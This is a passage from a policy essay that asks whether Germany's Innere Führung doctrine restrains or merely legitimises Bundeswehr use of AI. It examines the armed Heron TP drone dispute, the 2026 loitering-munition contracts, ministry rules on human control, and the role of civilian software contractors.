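Public attention has since grown because more Germans feel threatened by a possible war in Europe. Their share rose from 15 per cent in 2021 to 45 per cent in 2022, and was 41 per cent in 2024. People may well care more about a war that could reach them than about one far away, whether soldiers or machines do the fighting. Automation is therefore most likely to reduce public attention when Germany uses force far away and at little risk to itself. These survey questions were about threats and the size of the army, so they do not show whether Germans feel responsible for military AI.

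Güler argues that citizens are responsible, whether they feel it or not, because they elect the Bundestag, which the constitution makes answerable for the forces and their missions. Since parliament exposes soldiers to danger, it must equip them as well as possible, which may include AI. She concludes that the constitution even implies a duty to keep introducing new technology, but adds that the duty to protect soldiers must not become an excuse for delegating responsibility.

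Güler therefore wants civil society to take part in the debate, but she would keep that debate narrow. As long as a soldier decides whether to fire, she sees no new legal or ethical questions and no need to discuss AI together with Innere Führung. Research on automation bias makes this hard to accept, because a soldier can formally make the decision while exercising hardly any judgment. She also complains that exaggerated warnings of "dehumanised war" unsettle the public and slow procurement. Some warnings probably are exaggerated, but citizens cannot share responsibility for a technology if they hear only from people who want to buy it.

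The political scientist Nicole Deitelhoff, who also spoke in Potsdam, explained such delays better. She argued that democracies are slow on purpose, so that people can follow decisions and object to them. She conceded that a crisis may require more speed, but also called for an open debate about priorities and what the country is prepared to give up.

The Bundestag's votes on missions abroad are the most formal way society takes responsibility for force. Under the Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005, a deployment counts as armed if soldiers are involved in armed operations or are likely to be. A soldier in Germany who steers a drone over another continent is involved on any sensible reading. But a government that wanted to avoid a vote might argue that a largely automatic operation with no German soldiers abroad falls outside the definition. Parliament could prevent this by adding armed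 unmanned systems to the definition.

### Developers and contractors outside the Soldiers Act

When software takes over a soldier's task, some of the soldier's judgment moves to the people who write and maintain it. Developers decide which pictures count as howitzers and what confidence level the program must reach before it proposes an attack. A reconnaissance sergeant used to make such choices in the field, one vehicle at a time, but developers make them in advance for thousands of vehicles they never see.

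Civilian developers therefore hold part of the soldier's role without the legal position that goes with it. They have not sworn to defend the Federal Republic. The Soldiers Act does not oblige them to refuse criminal orders, although ordinary criminal law still applies to them. They are also freer to leave than soldiers, since a programmer who walks out is not guilty of military disobedience.

The defence ministry now wants a common self-understanding for the whole Bundeswehr, covering officials, civilian employees and judges as well as soldiers. According to Wöhrle-Chon's report, a project group planned to consult as many of them as possible in 2025 and 2026. Employees of private companies are not among the groups listed, even if they maintain the software a brigade depends on.

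Kümmel doubts that an organisation as varied as the Bundeswehr can agree on more than a few general sentences. He drafted some, including one in which each member promises to do everything "that I can justify" to support the Bundeswehr. This wording leaves room for conscience, and both programmers and sergeants could easily accept it.

A more drastic solution would be to let only soldiers develop and maintain software that selects targets. Everyone doing this work would then have the duties and protections of the citizen in uniform. But they would also be subject to orders, and some might be less willing to object than a civilian who can easily find another job. The Bundeswehr would lose many specialists too, because few of them want a military career.

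It seems better to leave developers as civilians and give them some of the soldier's rights by contract. The Bundeswehr could require companies to tell staff what their work is for and not to punish anyone who reports a danger to the ministry or to parliament. At present, a sergeant who labels training pictures can take a concern to the parliamentary commissioner without asking a superior, but a contractor's employee who does the same work does not have that right.

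## Whether Innere Führung limits German military AI or only justifies it

Protecting a contractor's employees who report a danger would cost the ministry little money, but one of their reports might delay a weapon. Whether the ministry would accept a delay for the sake of Innere Führung depends on how much the doctrine influences officials and politicians when they choose weapons. The doctrine's supporters see it as a limit on military AI. Critics suspect that politicians use ethical language to win acceptance for weapons they would have bought anyway.

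### The two hypotheses

According to the limiting hypothesis, the Bundeswehr would develop, buy or use AI differently if Germany had the same laws, allies, money and enemies but no Innere Führung. Any of the following would be evidence for this:

- Somebody rejected, changed or delayed a system because of the doctrine.
- Somebody has the authority to stop a system in the doctrine's name, even if this has not happened yet.
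- The forces accepted a military disadvantage for the doctrine's sake.

If Innere Führung only justifies German military AI, officials cite the doctrine but decide for other reasons. The doctrine would then appear in speeches and introductions, while the binding conditions would deal with cost, security or alliance rules. Ethical requirements would also disappear once officials no longer needed to persuade anyone.

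Innere Führung rests on the constitution, so it is easy to mistake legal limits for limits set by the doctrine. An army without the doctrine would still have to obey the law of war, so only restraint beyond what the law requires counts as evidence that Innere Führung limits military AI. But people can act on the doctrine's ideas without naming it. A politician who opposes a weapon because it makes killing too easy for its user is reasoning in line with Innere Führung, even if he has never read the regulation.

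The Bundeswehr accepted a military disadvantage when it decided against Palantir, which shows that a principle can limit its choice of technology. The principle in this case was sovereignty over its data, not Innere Führung.

Prometheus KI, the warning system that Högl and Jüngst used as their example of software a soldier must understand, is harder to classify. In October 2023 the federal government told parliament in *Beschaffung und Verwendung disruptiver digitaler Technologien in der Bundeswehr*, a reply to questions from the CDU/CSU, that the project would not continue. The Bundeswehr's innovation hub had recommended introducing the system, but the ministry decided only to use the project's findings elsewhere. The government gave no reason. Cost, quality or overlap with other software may explain the decision, so the case supports neither hypothesis.

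### The dispute over armed drones

The Heron TP is a large Israeli reconnaissance drone that can carry missiles. A ground crew flies it remotely and fires every missile itself. In 2018 the governing parties, CDU/CSU and SPD, agreed to lease it. They would arm it only after a detailed legal and ethical assessment and a separate decision by the Bundestag. The defence ministry held public discussions in 2020 and then proposed arming the drone.

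In December 2020 the SPD refused. Its co-leader Norbert Walter-Borjans said the line between defending soldiers' lives and killing by joystick was extremely thin. Leading Social Democrats also thought the public debate had not been broad enough. Fritz Felgentreu, the party's parliamentary defence spokesman, disagreed and gave up his post.

After the 2021 election, the SPD formed a government with the Greens and the FDP. In their coalition agreement that November, the three parties promised to allow armed drones under "binding and transparent" conditions, taking ethics and security into account. They ruled out extrajudicial killings. In April 2022 the Bundestag's budget committee approved the missiles, at a cost of about 150 million euros.

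The refusal therefore delayed the weapon by sixteen months, at least partly because of ethical concerns. The remark about the joystick is close to Innere Führung because it concerns how killing at a distance affects the judgment of the person doing it. Supporters of the armed drone could also appeal to the doctrine, since it requires superiors to care for their soldiers, and a patrol under fire is safer with an armed drone above it. Because both sides could cite Innere Führung, it could not settle the dispute.

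The SPD could stop the CDU/CSU from arming the drone because its coalition partner needed its votes. The same objection from an opposition party would probably have changed nothing. The moral question was still the same when the SPD later agreed. The parties reached their agreement in principle three months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so the invasion can't explain it, though the war probably made the April vote easier. The conditions gave the Social Democrats a way to consent, but the best known, the ban on extrajudicial killings, only restated existing law.

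Germany also accepted some military disadvantage. According to ZDFheute's *Haushaltsausschuss billigt Kamikaze-Drohnen für Bundeswehr*, the Bundeswehr long seemed to have fallen behind in the use of drones as weapons because of earlier political decisions. The sixteen-month delay alone probably did little military harm. Buying missiles and training crews takes time, so approval in December 2020 would hardly have put armed drones over Afghanistan before the last German soldiers left in June 2021.

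Some critics deny that the debate was serious. Pflüger (2026), a former member of parliament for the Left who writes for the peace movement's Informationsstelle Militarisierung, says that ethical criteria played a central role in 2020 and 2021 to legitimise the purchase. The civil-rights group Aktion Freiheit statt Angst complains in *Why does my rambling from yesterday bother me?* (2026) that Germany acquired the Heron TP without the broad public debate the Bundestag had decided on. The ministry did hold discussions, so the complaint can only be about how broad they were. But when the CDU/CSU asked in 2023 whether the ministry was planning a dialogue with society about ethical guidelines for AI, the federal government pointed to the FCAS ethics forum, a panel of invited experts.

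Pflüger's account leaves out the SPD's refusal. If ethical criteria had served only to legitimise a decision already made, the party would not have blocked it at the last moment and lost its own defence spokesman over it. Ethical concerns limited German policy in this case, but only while a party with enough votes insisted on them. Whether Innere Führung itself contributed anything is unproven.

### The loitering-munition contracts

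Ethical doubts had delayed a drone whose crew fires every missile, but there was hardly any dispute over drones that fly their own final attack. The Bundeswehr tested these loitering munitions in 2025, and according to taz's *Stark und Helsing erhalten Zuschlag*, the makers demonstrated what their weapons could do only at the end of that year. The budget committee approved the first series contracts on 25 February 2026.

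The ministry had wanted framework contracts worth up to 1.46 billion euros for Helsing and 2.86 billion for Stark. Each firm received a first order of about 269 million euros, according to DroneXL (2026), and the contracts run for seven years. ZDFheute reports that the first order covers several thousand munitions from each maker and that the Bundeswehr eventually wants tens of thousands. The brigade in Lithuania is to receive them first.

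Parliament did not simply approve the plan. According to MOPO's *„Wichtiger Schritt“: Bundeswehr bekommt Kamikazedrohnen*, the committee attached conditions in a special resolution. In April Table.Media's *The federal government plans to purchase Rheinmetall combat drones* (2026) reported a further planned purchase worth up to 2.4 billion euros. Defense Mirror's *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army’s Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract* describes some of its terms. The published conditions and assurances for all three makers respond to the following concerns:

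| Condition or assurance | Main concern |
|---|---|
| Orders from Helsing and Stark may not exceed one billion euros each without a new, fully justified proposal | Cost, and weapons that are still in development |
| The committee approves every further order individually, even below that limit | Cost, and technology that may soon be out of date |
| The ministry has to report to the committee | Parliamentary oversight |
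| Stark has assured the ministry in writing that its investor Peter Thiel has no access to operational matters | Foreign and political influence |
| Helsing and Stark build to the Bundeswehr's own specifications, and their munitions must pass German tests | Reliability |
| The Bundeswehr may withdraw from the Rheinmetall contract if the weapon fails to qualify | Reliability |

The spending limit cut the possible value of the February contracts by more than half. The rule on individual approval was also unusual, because the committee normally approves the whole value of a framework contract at once. Defence Minister Pistorius said that nobody knew whether drones would still dominate the war in five years, which is a good reason to buy in stages. According to Particle.news' *Germany Approves Rheinmetall Loitering Munitions for Bundeswehr Brigade in Lithuania*, the committee later cleared the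 Rheinmetall contract, which also provides for staged purchases.

None of the published conditions requires a person to approve each attack. ZDFheute writes that the munitions wait over a target until an operator orders the attack. taz's *Bundeswehr entscheidet über Drohnen* describes an operator who assigns a target, which the weapon then attacks autonomously. Both are journalists' descriptions of how the weapons work, and neither says that parliament requires human approval. According to MOPO, the Bundeswehr's specifications differ enough from the Ukrainian versions that the German munitions no longer count as combat-proven. Those specifications may require human approval, but if only the ministry and the makers know the rule, they can change it without a public debate.

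According to taz, the ministry also classifies the drones as munitions rather than aircraft because this makes certification easier. The classification is understandable, since nobody sits in the drones and they are meant to be destroyed. However, Rieks had pointed out that aviation authorities refuse to certify systems whose behaviour they cannot predict. Munitions have to pass their own safety tests, but the ministry has avoided the authorities most used to checking whether a system is predictable.

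The committee can stop a weapon when it wants to. In the same month it held up a laser for shooting down drones. Germany was to pay 462 million euros for a 60-kilowatt demonstrator, while the Netherlands had bought a 100-kilowatt one for 190 million. Per kilowatt, the German laser would have cost about four times as much. Members wanted to look at the market more widely first.

Members have less time for each purchase than they used to. The ministry must submit every contract worth more than 25 million euros to the budget committee. Funk (2026), another critic from the Informationsstelle Militarisierung, counts 46 such proposals worth 23.3 billion euros in 2021 and 103 worth 82.98 billion in 2025, and says parliament approved them with little scrutiny. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* for the committee lists a framework contract for medium-range loitering munitions as item 11. The cuts of February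 2026 show that members still read some proposals closely, though as budget experts.

Pflüger complained shortly before the vote that the ministry was buying the munitions without the ethical criteria of the earlier debate, and that the public was discussing only whether they worked. The published conditions support his complaint. The governing parties could answer that they had settled the ethical question in 2021 and 2022, and that Germany's commitment to human control covers every weapon. But the earlier compromise covered a drone whose crew fires each missile, and it contains no rule for officers on what a munition may do after its radio link fails.

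Aktion Freiheit statt Angst goes further and calls the munitions purely offensive, although the Basic Law allows the Bundeswehr to be used only for defence. It says that such drones must kill because they are not supposed to return. This argument is weak because artillery shells do not return either, and a brigade defending Lithuania has to be able to hit the guns firing at it.

Money, technical maturity and ownership limited these contracts, and deterrence on NATO's eastern flank justified them. Neither the minister nor the committee mentions Innere Führung in the reports on the vote, so the doctrine did not even serve as a justification. Parliament could still change this, because it has to approve every further order. Before the next one, members could ask the ministry to show that the munition can attack only targets a person has chosen, and make funding depend on the answer.

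### The clause against restricting AI

The ministry names Innere Führung in K-9000/102. It also sets the principle that the whole concept should be applied to enable responsible use of AI and not substantially restrict or delay it. This clause protects only *responsible* use, and the word "substantially" leaves room for smaller restrictions. Critics could take the clause as proof that the technology comes first, but that reading overlooks both qualifications. A planner who thinks a system violates Innere Führung can argue that using it would not be responsible and that the clause does not apply.

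That planner would need an official procedure in which the argument counts. Before a system enters service, it must pass a conformity check and receive a permit for use, and weapons must also pass a separate legal review. The conformity check covers laws, regulations, NATO's principles, ethical norms and basic democratic values, but the BMVg does not list Innere Führung. An examiner could count the doctrine among the ethical norms, but one who wanted to approve the system could ignore it without breaking any rule of the check.

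The defence ministry's rule on national standards weakens the doctrine further. The ministry wants its risk management, testing and validation to follow common NATO and EU standards, and will add national requirements only if they are legally or politically unavoidable. Innere Führung is a German doctrine, so almost any test derived from it would be a national addition. A test for violations of human dignity would probably be legally unavoidable. But the command that would let a conscientious objector pass a target to a second operator would be useful, not unavoidable, so planners would have a good reason to leave out the test for it.

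The rule has a sensible purpose. If all 32 NATO members added their own tests, a German drone would be slow to enter service and hard to connect with a Dutch one. But the rule puts common standards first in exactly the cases where the doctrine would add something to them.

European law receives far more attention in the document. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The ministry wants to use this exemption wherever it can, because disclosure could endanger secrets, and paperwork could slow the growth of the forces. But it warns in an annex that the European Court of Justice has interpreted similar exceptions narrowly. Software is therefore not exempt just because the Bundeswehr uses it, and project staff must record its purpose early and justify borderline cases.

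They have to take this trouble because a court might one day disagree with them. A planner who misjudges Innere Führung runs no comparable risk. The parliamentary commissioner can criticise the project but cannot stop it.

The doctrine's position has improved slightly since 2023. When the CDU/CSU asked which ethical guidelines the ministry used for AI, the Bundesregierung named NATO's six principles and human control but not Innere Führung. It added that Germany had successfully pushed for those principles in the alliance's 2021 AI strategy. The American defence department, which does not use Innere Führung, had already adopted a very similar list in 2020, which weakens the argument that the doctrine influenced German policy indirectly through NATO.

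Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, would apply a stricter test. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people and requires meaningful human control over all others. For such campaigners, a government accepts a limit only when it gives up a weapon it might otherwise use. Germany's rejection of fully autonomous weapons hardly meets that test, given the ministry's narrow definition of LAWS.

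The nine conditions for human control restrict what the Bundeswehr may do, but the ministry derives them from the Paris Declaration, the law of war and its joint position with France, not from Innere Führung. K-9000/102 better fits the hypothesis that Innere Führung only justifies military AI, since the ministry cites the doctrine but gives nobody the authority to stop a system on the basis of it. K-9000/102 is still new, however, and a single permit refused on the basis of Innere Führung would be strong evidence that the doctrine does limit military AI.

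### Complaints about too much caution

Other critics think Germany restrains itself far too much. Zowislo-Grünewald and colleagues wrote their paper after a workshop in October 2025 with 53 participants from Germany and Estonia. They see low tolerance for mistakes, over-cautious leaders, a rigid reading of the precautionary principle, and a "valley of death" of several years between an idea and its introduction. They want the Bundeswehr to make full use of what the law permits rather than restrict itself more than the law requires.

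Zowislo-Grünewald and colleagues would also let weapons decide and attack by themselves within a fixed zone, with a person able to step in. Such weapons would react faster and be harder to jam. The proposal resembles the mission frame in K-9000/102, except that the ministry permits autonomous attacks under conditions, while the proposal makes them an aim.

If they are right, caution does limit German military AI. But they do not list Innere Führung among the obstacles, although they have every reason to name them all. They mention it only as a place to teach a kind of Hippocratic oath for people who develop and use military AI. This suggests that procurement rules, fear of mistakes and divided responsibilities cause the delays, and that officers who want more autonomy do not find the doctrine much of a hindrance.

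Werner also wants the Bundeswehr to make more use of AI, and he treats ethics as a condition for this. He argues that handing the "decision" to kill over to machines is new, and that society will accept a comprehensive AI doctrine only if it has a sound ethical foundation. Ethics is supposed to win acceptance here, which seems to fit the view that Innere Führung only justifies military AI, but a justification can also restrict those who use it. If a minister promises that people will stay in control, journalists and members of parliament can judge the next weapon by that promise.

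This works only if enough people take the promise seriously. In December 2020 a governing party did, and the government had to wait for its armed drone. In February 2026 the Greens and the Left objected to an investor, immature technology and the makers' profits, but no party with the power to block the contracts insisted on ethical conditions. Whether this kind of ethical argument limits a purchase therefore depends on who needs to be convinced.

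### The argument from habit

Supporters of Innere Führung can object that looking for vetoes is the wrong test, because the doctrine is meant to shape people. An officer who has learned to ask whether he could answer for an attack may never propose a weapon that selects people by their body heat. A researcher who counts rejected systems would then miss the doctrine's effect, because there was no proposal to reject.

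There is some evidence for this. Until about 2024, most publicly known German projects used AI for situation pictures, warnings and decision support rather than for attack. Planners' scruples could explain this, but so could their having little money for software and no clear idea of what to ask for. Within about two years the Bundeswehr was ordering loitering munitions by the thousand, although its officers' ethical convictions had presumably not changed. If habit had held them back, it quickly stopped doing so once the threat grew. It may survive in the expectation that an operator still assigns the target.

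The best support for the argument from habit is the defence ministry's plan to teach leaders to permit or limit AI, answer for their choice, and set an example for how their staff use AI every day. However, the ministry does not mention Innere Führung when describing these aims, and its list of contents for the extended AI course includes neither the doctrine nor conscience. Soldiers learn about both in other lessons and will have to make the connection to AI themselves. In October 2023 the ministry told parliament that it had not adapted basic training to what the war in Ukraine had shown about AI and software.

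Good judgment among German officers alone would not prove the argument. The American cadets at West Point resisted wrong advice from an AI better than civilians did without being taught Innere Führung, so any thorough military education might have the same effect.

The Bundeswehr could test whether Innere Führung itself improves officers' judgment. One group of officers would take a course that applies the doctrine to targeting software, another would get the same number of hours of technical training, and both would then review the same mixture of correct and false targets. If the first group rejected more false targets without rejecting more correct ones, the doctrine would have improved their judgment. To test whether that improvement holds under pressure, the exercise would also need a commander who demands faster approvals.

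Outside exercises, the ministry could record each time a commander switches off or restricts an AI system, why they did it, and how their superior responded. If commanders did this for reasons of conscience or responsibility and their superiors let the decisions stand, Innere Führung would be limiting military AI even if no office had ever issued a veto.
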